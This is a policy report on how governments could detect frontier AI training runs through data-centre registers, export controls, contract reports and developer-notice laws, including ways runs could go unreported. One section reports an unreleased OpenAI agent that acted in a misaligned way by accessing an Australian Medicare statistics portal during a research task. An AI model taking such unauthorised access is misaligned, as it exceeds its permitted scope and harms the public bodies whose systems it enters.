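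Evasion means breaking a duty that applies, for example by giving a cloud provider a false name. A company that builds a 9 MW data centre because it needs 9 MW is not evading a 10 MW reporting threshold. A developer that trains in Malaysia because power is cheap there is not evading anything either. TechSpot reports that xAI may have put its Colossus 2 gas turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval, which is also a lawful choice.

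Lawmakers need to change the rule if lawful choices leave too many runs unreported, and they need checks and penalties to deter evasion. A change in the rules can also turn lawful avoidance into evasion. Until 19 November 2026, American export rules generally let a data centre in Southeast Asia rent advanced chips to a Chinese developer. The data centre now needs a licence if it supplies more than a modest amount of computing.

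### Capacity below a threshold

If a threshold applies to each site separately, an owner with several smaller sites may have nothing to report. For example, a British developer with four 8 MW halls in different towns would be below the Bill's 10 MW threshold at each one. With GB300 chips, the four halls together could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Australia's proposed grouping rule would not combine them either, because it covers only buildings that work as a single unit.

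The new American export rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, even when they are in different places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". This unit combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes, and an H100 is rated at about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which need roughly 1 MW and could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 8 bits.

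The rule treats data centres as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That could describe almost any large cloud company's sites, whether or not they work on the same training run. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether the rule combines their sites, and suggests that the industry comment on how the rule aggregates them.

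A reporting duty could instead add up all the AI chips that one corporate group owns or rents in the country. The four British halls would then count as 32 MW wherever they were. The duty should count only AI chips, because a bank or supermarket chain with many ordinary server rooms could otherwise exceed 10 MW without being able to train a large model.

### One run at several sites

Large developers already divide runs between sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread one 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Officials would probably know about every site in the 10 GW run, since each would use hundreds of megawatts, but they might not know that the sites were training the same model.

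*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from decentralised training, in which many participants pool their computers. The main technical obstacle is communication, since chips normally exchange results after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed.

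A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces communication between locations by letting each one process up to 500 batches before it exchanges results. But training becomes less efficient as locations are added, and going from one to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 locations would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model, though Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

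The table compares the largest internet-trained models with two hypothetical networks from the same study.

| Run or network | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | 800 to 8,000 times smaller |
| A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 25 times smaller |
| An AI network with as much money invested as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times larger |

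Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. Computing power equal to its peak would be enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but not for a current frontier run.

Decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely this decade, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by contrast, warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. Epoch AI's argument is more convincing for frontier training, because a company with billions of dollars can build an efficient data centre instead. Decentralised projects could still train models that matter without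 reaching the frontier.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the first stage of training, because computers can generate attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. To train INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines. Those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. If a larger developer worked this way, a register of big clusters might include only the site that updated the model.

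The best remedy is to require the developer to report the whole run, wherever its parts take place, and each facility to report its own capacity. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also suggests asking internet providers to look for traffic that might indicate distributed training, but warns that capable adversaries might evade this. This monitoring would also cover many people who have nothing to do with AI. Public decentralised projects are easier to find because they have to advertise for participants.

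### Training on rented computers abroad

A national register can't cover a data centre in another country. Chinese developers provide the best evidence of how often this matters. American export controls stop them from buying the most advanced NVIDIA chips, so many rent them abroad. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article about the growing legal risk of renting in Southeast Asia, says that companies commonly train models abroad and run them in China.

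The most prominent case is that of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model scored nearly as high as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed. The public accusation came only after the release, and if it is correct, the public had no earlier sign of the run from Thai or American infrastructure law.

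Other evidence shows how easily demand moves between countries:

- In early November, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described approaches to European providers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot mainly wanted inference capacity but also asked about training clusters.
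- AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Chinese companies contacted overseas data centres to reserve capacity before the United States could tighten its rules.
- Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that NVIDIA set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota.

The US government acted within days, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use controlled chips to supply significant computing to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies even if the data centre takes on the customer after installing the chips. Data centres that already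 had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule had at least one immediate effect. According to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot that same week cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. For scale, Anthropic pays SpaceX about that much every four days.

American officials could learn about a Chinese developer's plans from a licence application before the developer starts computing. But the rule is a trade control, so it gives them no information about a French or Japanese developer that trains in Malaysia. American companies can also send chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new licence for those countries if the exporter files reports. Those reports should help Commerce find American-owned clusters there, though they cover chips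 rather than training. The host governments get no reports under the rule.

Allies could close much of this gap by sharing the contract reports proposed in the previous section. Suppose one developer rents enough capacity for 6 × 10^25 FLOP in Australia, 7 × 10^25 in the United Kingdom and 5 × 10^25 in Japan. No single government would see a contract for 10^26 FLOP, but the three contracts together would provide enough for 1.8 × 10^26. To add up the contracts, the governments would need to define compute and identify owners and clusters in the same way.

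An international agreement's coverage would depend on which countries joined. One limited to the United States' traditional allies would leave out the Malaysian state of Johor. Research cited by Caijing shows that contracted data centre capacity there grew from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW, which is more than the estimated capacity of the United Kingdom. A government could still require its own developers to report what they train in countries that don't join, but this would not cover foreign developers.

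### Owners behind intermediaries

Adding up contracts by customer works only if officials know which customers share a beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls them, even through other companies. Most corporate groups have subsidiaries for ordinary reasons such as tax and liability. Using a shell company to deceive a provider about who is in control is evasion, and according to Caijing, it could have broken American law even before the November rule.

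The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. Its ultimate-parent test identifies the company behind a subsidiary in Singapore, but it is less clear how well the test works when influence comes from money or contracts. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and the company denies illegally diverting any to China. Financing a company is lawful and doesn't prove control, but a check limited to shareholders might have missed this connection. Australia's asset register has a similar limit, because it exempts lenders whose only interest is security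 for a loan.

A useful check would therefore cover who is paying for the contract and who will decide what the chips compute, as well as who owns the customer. The provider should compare the answers with company registers and repeat the check when ownership changes. Reuters found the Speedmatrix link in Singapore business filings, so some of these checks need no secret intelligence. Where a register doesn't list beneficial owners, the provider could require documents from the customer and decline the contract if it couldn't verify them.

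### Thresholds that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate of about threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

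Suppose a model that can help attack a power grid takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years from now with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the developer would need only 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than the INTELLECT-1 project used to train a model over the internet. The sixtyfold estimate may be wrong, but even at the threefold rate, the compute needed would be well below a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

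Developers also spend the savings on bigger runs, so a fixed threshold would still cover the frontier, along with a growing number of ordinary runs. A government could raise the threshold over time if it only wants to know about the most capable models, but it would have to lower the threshold and accept many more reports if it wants to know about every model with a particular dangerous ability.

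Training compute also leaves out work done after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates many answers or reasons for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this extra inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26, though the figures are illustrative rather than measured. Ansari points out that neither the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, nor President Biden's revoked order attached any duty to inference compute. A developer can also start from an existing model or train on a rival's outputs (distillation). Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If that is right, K3's own training compute would understate what went into its abilities.

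Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to look at first. Lawmakers can keep them useful by setting the threshold in regulations and requiring a yearly review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation. Each review could look for the smallest training run that has produced a model with the ability that worries officials.

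Reports based on the size of a cluster or contract would also cover large-scale inference, because they depend on the chips' capacity, whatever the customer uses them for. This is another advantage over a duty that applies only to training. Such reports would still miss inference on small machines. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on just a few, which no data centre register could reasonably cover.

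### Checking operators' declarations

All of these remedies depend on companies telling the truth. Officials can check some of the companies' declarations against satellite images, grid records and chip sales, none of which the companies fully control.

Epoch AI's data centre database shows how much outsiders can establish from public evidence. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 American sites at launch, with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage of that capacity at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, just below the latest estimate of 46%, which has a wide margin of error.

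The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Under the earlier assumptions, that would still be enough to match Grok 4's training compute in about ten weeks.

Analysts estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. When Epoch AI checked this method against other evidence, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures, after it had adjusted its model to fit them. The usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so if the estimate is 100 MW, the real figure is probably between about 71 and 140 MW. Officials could use that estimate to challenge an operator that declared 20 MW, but not one that declared 80 MW.

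Epoch AI made a larger mistake when it first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had misidentified the cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's database is also weaker on sites below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so a government would need to train its own analysts.

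Grid records could provide a second figure for a site's power. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has drafted registration requirements for large computing customers, according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*. A register of these customers could help officials find data centres missing from a security register. A site that generated its own power might still be missing from both, although satellite images would probably show the generators.

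Officials could check the total capacity declared nationally against chip sales. If a country imported enough chips for 500 MW and its operators declared only 400 MW, officials would know to look for the rest, though some chips might still be waiting for installation. Sales records also don't reliably show where chips end up. Caijing reports that NVIDIA bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but that more than 99% of the equipment goes elsewhere.

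A pending criminal case shows how much computing could disappear between a sale and an installation. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to AsiaOne, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the defendants. At Epoch AI's average costs, $2.5 billion buys nearly 100 MW of computing equipment. If all of it were H100s in one cluster, the cluster could come close to Grok 4's training compute in 100 days.

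Barnett argues that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all new chips. A record of each chip's serial number, updated at every resale and installation, would let officials compare sales with operators' declarations. It would not cover chips that had already gone missing.

### Which runs are hard to miss?

The share of the world's chips that Epoch AI covers can be a misleading guide to how many training runs would be visible. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 15,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or about 0.1% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if a government had known about 99% of those chips, the remaining 1% could have supported ten such runs at once.

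A run's size relative to its site is therefore a better guide to whether officials would notice it. The table assumes that the remedies include contract reports, developer reports and sharing among allies.

| Training run | Likely notice under the laws of late 2026 | Likely notice with the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| First run at a new campus of 100 MW or more | Good notice of the site, little of the run | Good |
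| Later run at the same campus | Little or none | Good, if the developer must report each run |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP on a small part of a large cloud site | Little or none | Good |
| Run divided among several domestic providers | Little or none | Good, if officials can link the contracts to one owner |
| Run on rented chips in an allied country | A US licence application, if the developer is Chinese | Good |
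| Run in a country that shares nothing | Possibly satellite images of the site | Poor, unless the developer's home country requires a report |
| Capable model trained below the threshold | None | Poor until officials revise the threshold |

A new campus of several hundred megawatts is the hardest project to miss, because satellites, permits and power companies would all provide evidence of it long before training began. A known developer's training run at a site that has already operated for a year is much easier to miss, although the developer may not want to hide it and would probably answer if a government asked.

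## Should governments stretch security laws or put the duty on AI developers?

Governments should make developers report large training runs, because developers know about the runs first and know the most about them. Security laws are better suited to recording which sites could support a run, and officials can use those records to check developers' reports. Among the laws passed so far that regulate AI developers, only the European Union's AI Act requires a notice that should arrive before or during training. Australia is preparing a law that could also require one, but the duties its government has announced concern security, testing and incidents.

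### What security laws already offer

A government that uses an existing law can start sooner. Australia's Department of Home Affairs already has a confidential register, penalties for companies that don't answer its questions, and staff who deal with infrastructure companies. A new AI regulator would have to recruit people with rare skills. When the Australian government announced one in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

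Security laws can also apply to a building before any model exists, and they don't rely on the developer to come forward. Suppose a little-known company rents 30 MW of data centre capacity in Melbourne. It may not think of itself as a frontier developer, and an AI regulator may never have heard of it. If the landlord had to report large new customers, officials would find out about the company.

The SOCI Act also includes emergency powers. If a serious incident at a critical asset threatens national security and the company can't or won't deal with it, the minister for home affairs can authorise officials to direct the company to act. If the incident is a cyberattack, the minister can bring in the Australian Signals Directorate as a last resort. These powers could matter if thieves were copying a model's weights from a Sydney data centre, provided the Act covered the site.

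*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on Australia's 2024 cyber security bills, argued for extending the Act to AI. It recommended explicitly including AI systems and models in the definition of a critical data storage or processing asset. It also suggested using existing risk management powers against national security risks from AI, and mentioning "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in the explanatory memorandum, the official guide to a bill. Australian courts can consult the memorandum when an Act is unclear, so this small change would have made it easier to defend using the law for AI.

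### Purposes that fit badly

Security laws give officials powers for particular purposes, which may not cover an ordinary training run. The SOCI Act is about risks to critical infrastructure, such as sabotage, outages and hostile control. A data centre could run without a fault and still produce a model that later helps someone attack a bank. If the minister made a rule requiring operators to report training runs, a company could challenge it in court as going beyond the Act, and either house of Parliament could disallow it.

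In the United States, CFIUS has less discretion, because its conditions must address a national security risk that arises from the transaction. Suppose a Canadian pension fund buys a data centre company in Ohio whose main tenant trains frontier models. The tenant's models would be just as dangerous without the sale, so CFIUS would struggle to justify a condition about training runs. The Australian Treasurer can often apply a broader "national interest" test, but must still be satisfied that a condition is necessary to protect that interest.

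Courts have generally been reluctant to second-guess governments on national security, though they have enforced procedural and legal limits:

- **United States.** In *Ralls* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court would not review the President's judgement about the risk, but held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.
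- **United Kingdom.** In 2024, the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment company LetterOne, which ministers had ordered to sell a regional broadband provider. The court gave ministers wide latitude in assessing the risk.
- **European Union.** In *Xella*, the Hungarian quarry case, the Court of Justice also held that Hungary could not block the sale to protect local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. A government needed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

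A government would probably win in the British or American courts if it followed the right procedure and could show a link between a training run and national security. Its case would be weaker if it used a narrow power as a shortcut, as the US Energy Information Administration found when it tried to survey cryptocurrency miners under emergency rules.

Stretching a security law can also make companies less willing to share information. Under Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024, when a company voluntarily tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an incident, officials can generally use the information only for purposes such as responding to the incident, and not to enforce other laws, except criminal ones, against the company. Parliament included this limit so that companies under attack would ask for help early. If companies came to see the same officials as AI regulators, their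 lawyers would probably advise them to say less.

The theft of weights fits the purpose of security laws much better. A foreign intelligence service would have reason to target a data centre that held a frontier model, so the operator may need better protection than for ordinary customer data. A rule could therefore require operators to tell the government when a customer says it will store the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The weights exist from the first day of training, so the report would also reveal the run. The government could defend such a rule as protection for a critical asset, without claiming that the SOCI Act covers everything a model might do after release.

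### Can the information reach the people who assess AI risk?

Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test models and advise ministers about them. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, Australia's institute is meant to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities and share information about risks. The institute could use facility data to work out when a new model might need testing. Whether it can lawfully receive that data depends on the secrecy rules in the law another department used to collect it.

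| Source of the data | Main rule on sharing | Could an AI safety institute receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| SOCI Act register | The Secretary of Home Affairs can share it with ministers who have listed responsibilities, and their departments, to help them do their work | Probably, because the institute is part of the industry department |
| CFIUS filings | The chair can approve sharing with US agencies and allied governments, as far as national security requires | Yes, with approval |
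| UK investment filings | The government can share them with public authorities in Britain and abroad for listed purposes, including protecting national security | Yes, for national security work |
| EU screening information | Recipients can use it only for the purpose for which it was requested | Not for general AI oversight |

In Australia, the answer depends partly on how the government is organised. The institute belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and industry policy is one of the responsibilities listed in the SOCI Act. If the planned AI regulator reported to a minister without a listed responsibility, it might not have the same access. Parliament could avoid this by naming the regulator in the Act.

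Access would also come with limits. Someone who receives protected information under the SOCI Act can normally use it only for the purpose they received it for, and unauthorised disclosure carries a penalty of up to two years in prison. If the institute learned from the register that a developer was operating a 100 MW cluster in Sydney, it could plan its own testing, but it would need separate authority before telling its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The American and British investment laws are more useful for sharing information abroad, because both provide for disclosure to foreign governments.

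The EU rule is the strictest. When one member state asks another about an investment, it can use the answer only for screening. The Commission's trade officials, who handle screening, could not simply pass a description of a planned data centre to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees advanced models. National authorities also hold the original filings under their own laws, some of which may be more flexible.

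None of these rules requires officials to share information. An official handling investment filings would have to recognise that a data centre mattered to AI safety, then get permission to pass the information on. A better law would require the register's staff to send the institute every entry above a set size, such as 10 MW, along with later changes, so that the institute could decide what was important.

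### When a developer has to tell the government

Developer laws avoid most of the problem with purposes, because legislators wrote them to address the risks of AI models. Their main weakness for early warning is that most of their duties begin when a developer releases a model or something goes wrong.

#### The EU's AI Act

In its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, after the model reaches that threshold or the developer knows that it will. According to the Act's introductory text, developers can know this before training ends because training takes considerable planning, including reserving computers in advance.

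The second trigger should produce a notice before training starts, because a developer that has reserved chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP already knows that it will pass 10^25. Even if the developer waits until it crosses the threshold, the notice will arrive early in a large run. If training progresses evenly over 100 days, a run of 10^27 FLOP passes 10^25 on the first day, so the notice is due by about day 15. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over the same period, it is due by day 24. If OpenAI began training GPT-6 Astra at the start of January 2026 and planned to offer it in Europe, the notice would have been due by mid-January at the latest, more than seven months before the release.

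The EU counts computing used to improve a model before deployment, including initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The computing a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning would therefore probably count, even though chip monitoring might miss it.

But the notice applies only to developers that put a model on the EU market. The Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so a developer that trained a model for its own staff could argue that it did not have to give notice. The Act also exempts models developed only for military or national security purposes. A company that keeps a powerful model private, or sells it only outside Europe, could therefore train it without telling the Commission.

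The notice must include evidence that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The Act does not explicitly require the location of the computers or the dates of the run, but the Commission can ask for more information. In April 2025, the AI Office opened a *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) on which developers and models the duties cover. The final guidelines, published that July, describe two ways to estimate training compute, which are also useful for checking a developer's figures.

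The duty to notify began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, a stronger deterrent than the $10,000 fine for ignoring an American industry survey.

#### California, New York and Illinois

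California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started training one and intend to use that many. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect model weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its guide *Frontier AI regulations* that the framework's commitments are legally binding and that breaking them can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

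A developer can come under SB 53 when it starts training a model, but it doesn't have to tell California that it has started. It must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

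The best chance of earlier notice comes from a less prominent duty, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Anthropic could have mentioned Mythos Preview in a quarterly summary at the end of March 2026, a week before announcing it, but a summary due in late April would have been too late. By either date, Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model.

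New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, which should give officials a list of companies to contact. Registration covers the company, not each training run, so a registered developer could start its next model without filing anything new.

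Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find a training run in progress, but the audit could just as easily take place two months before the run begins. The auditor's main job is to check whether the developer follows its safety framework, not to alert the state to new models.

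The revenue test leaves a gap in the state laws. A new laboratory might raise $5 billion and spend it on a frontier run before selling anything. It would have had no revenue in the previous year, so California's framework and internal use duties would not apply, although it would still have to report critical incidents and publish some information at release. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so it would cover the same laboratory if it planned to sell the model in Europe.

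| Law | What triggers the main duty | Notice before training? | Notice during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reaching 10^25 FLOP, or knowing the model will reach it | Yes, if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Publishing a framework, releasing a model, an incident, or a scheduled internal use summary | No | Possibly, if staff use an early version |
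| New York RAISE Act | Registering, publishing a framework, releasing a model or an incident | Of the company, not the run | Only if an incident occurs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, incident and audit duties | No | Only through an incident or a well-timed audit |

### What a notice before training should contain

Companies have already promised to tell governments some of this. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, information too sensitive to publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers how companies could put this into practice.

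Belfield suggests sharing the run's expected dates, the planned compute, the model's expected capabilities, the cluster's location and ownership, and the measures that protect it. A developer can estimate most of these before the run starts. Expected capabilities are the least certain, since Anthropic noticed signs of Mythos Preview's unusual abilities only during training. The government would therefore need an update if tests during the run produced unexpected results.

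Developers should give the exact dates and site of a training run only to the government. If a developer published them, rivals could plan around its next release and thieves would know when the weights were becoming valuable. The public could still learn that a developer had filed a notice, or how many runs companies had reported in a year.

A law that applies when a developer "knows" a model will pass a threshold also leaves room for argument about when a plan becomes firm. A fixed deadline would be clearer. The law could require developers to file a notice at least 30 days before starting any run expected to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and to correct the notice if the planned compute doubled or the work moved to another site. A developer that decided to extend a smaller run past the threshold would file when it made that decision.

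### Australia's plan for AI standards

In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate national AI standards. *Office of AI*, a page from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says the new office will design the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia". Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

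PM&C's September consultation paper treats large data centres and AI training separately. For data centres, it proposes requirements on energy, water, costs to consumers, local consultation and skills. The section "Conditions for AI training" argues that training in Australia would benefit the country's security and safety. It also covers investment in local skills and research, and support for writers, musicians and others in the creative industries. The government wants nationally consistent rules that speed up approvals, and says they will complement state planning systems without duplicating them.

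International Business Times reports that companies authorised to carry out large-scale training would have to meet binding safety and security standards and notify federal authorities of "reportable AI incidents". Authorisation would give the government notice before a company's first run, but it would give notice of later runs only if the company needed a new authorisation each time. A single authorisation to train models in Australia would have the same weakness as foreign investment review.

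The reported 30 MW threshold for data centres is better suited to the paper's concern with electricity and water than to monitoring AI training. With GB300 chips and 8-bit numbers, a site just below 30 MW could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With Vera Rubin chips, it could reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.4 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The separate coverage of companies that train at large scale could close this gap if the law defines "large scale" by training compute rather than building size.

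One energy proposal would require large data centres to reduce their demand when the regional grid was under stress, and could produce useful information as a side effect. To agree on the size of the reduction, an operator would need to know which of its customers could stop work at short notice. Many training runs can pause and resume from a saved copy of the model, whereas a service that answers questions from hospital staff can't easily stop. Grid officials could therefore learn that a site had a large interruptible workload, but not whether it was a frontier run or a series of experiments.

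The consultation closed on 9 October. By then, an incident involving an unreleased model had drawn the government's attention to what developers were not telling it.

### The Medicare incident and the new regulator

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health statistics portal, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as browsing websites and running code. The portal covers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the later review describe the agent as a non-public model that undertook misaligned activity during an internet research task. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

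Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. The government commissioned a rapid review and, on 10 November, accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it had developed. The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

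On the same day, Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies must allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. The regulator will be able to seek significant penalties. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that companies must release safety frameworks and that the regulator will work with the AI Safety Institute, which will carry out the independent assessments.

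The incident is a strong argument for putting duties on developers. Even a complete register of Australian data centres would probably not have helped, because the agent could have reached the portal from computers anywhere in the world. A law that applies only once a model is released would not have covered it, because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI had the information the government needed but did not pass it on for about three months.

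Existing incident laws might not have required a report either. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely. An agent's entry into a statistics portal, with minor consequences, may not qualify. Australia's review would set a lower threshold by including misaligned behaviour in its own right, but the government still has to decide how serious the behaviour must be.

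The incident is weaker evidence for requiring notice of training runs. If OpenAI had told Australia in January that it was training a large model, officials still would not have known that an agent would enter the Medicare portal in June. But they would have known whom to call about the model, and the institute could have asked to test it before OpenAI let it browse the internet.

None of the duties announced in November clearly requires a company to report that it is about to train a model. Two of them could lead to such a requirement, because a regulator can't check security controls during development without knowing when development is happening, and evaluators need time to prepare. Parliament could use the 2027 legislation to require notice before training. The duty should apply to developers that train in Australia and to those that offer their models there, wherever they train them.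 It would then cover a model that an American company trained in Texas for Australian customers, which no Australian data centre law can do.

Australia might struggle to enforce the duty against a foreign company with no Australian office. It would have more influence over a company that wanted to train at a site like the planned OpenAI and NEXTDC campus, because the company would need approvals and probably a grid connection. For other companies, the main sanction would be losing access to Australian customers, and the government may hesitate to cut off a model that hospitals and banks already use.

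### Using facility and developer reports to check each other

The two kinds of report often come from different companies, so officials can compare them and find discrepancies that neither would reveal alone. Suppose a developer tells the regulator that it will train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days at a Melbourne data centre. The cloud provider reports that the developer has rented 15 MW of GB300 chips, which can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Either the developer has overestimated the run or more than half of it will take place somewhere else, and officials can ask which.

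The comparison works less well when the developer has more capacity than it needs. If it rented 100 MW, it could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It might declare a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and say the rest was for experiments and inference. If the run were really twice as large, it would still fit within the rented capacity. Facility reports can therefore expose a declared run that is too big for the declared sites, but they can't show that a developer at a large site has declared everything.

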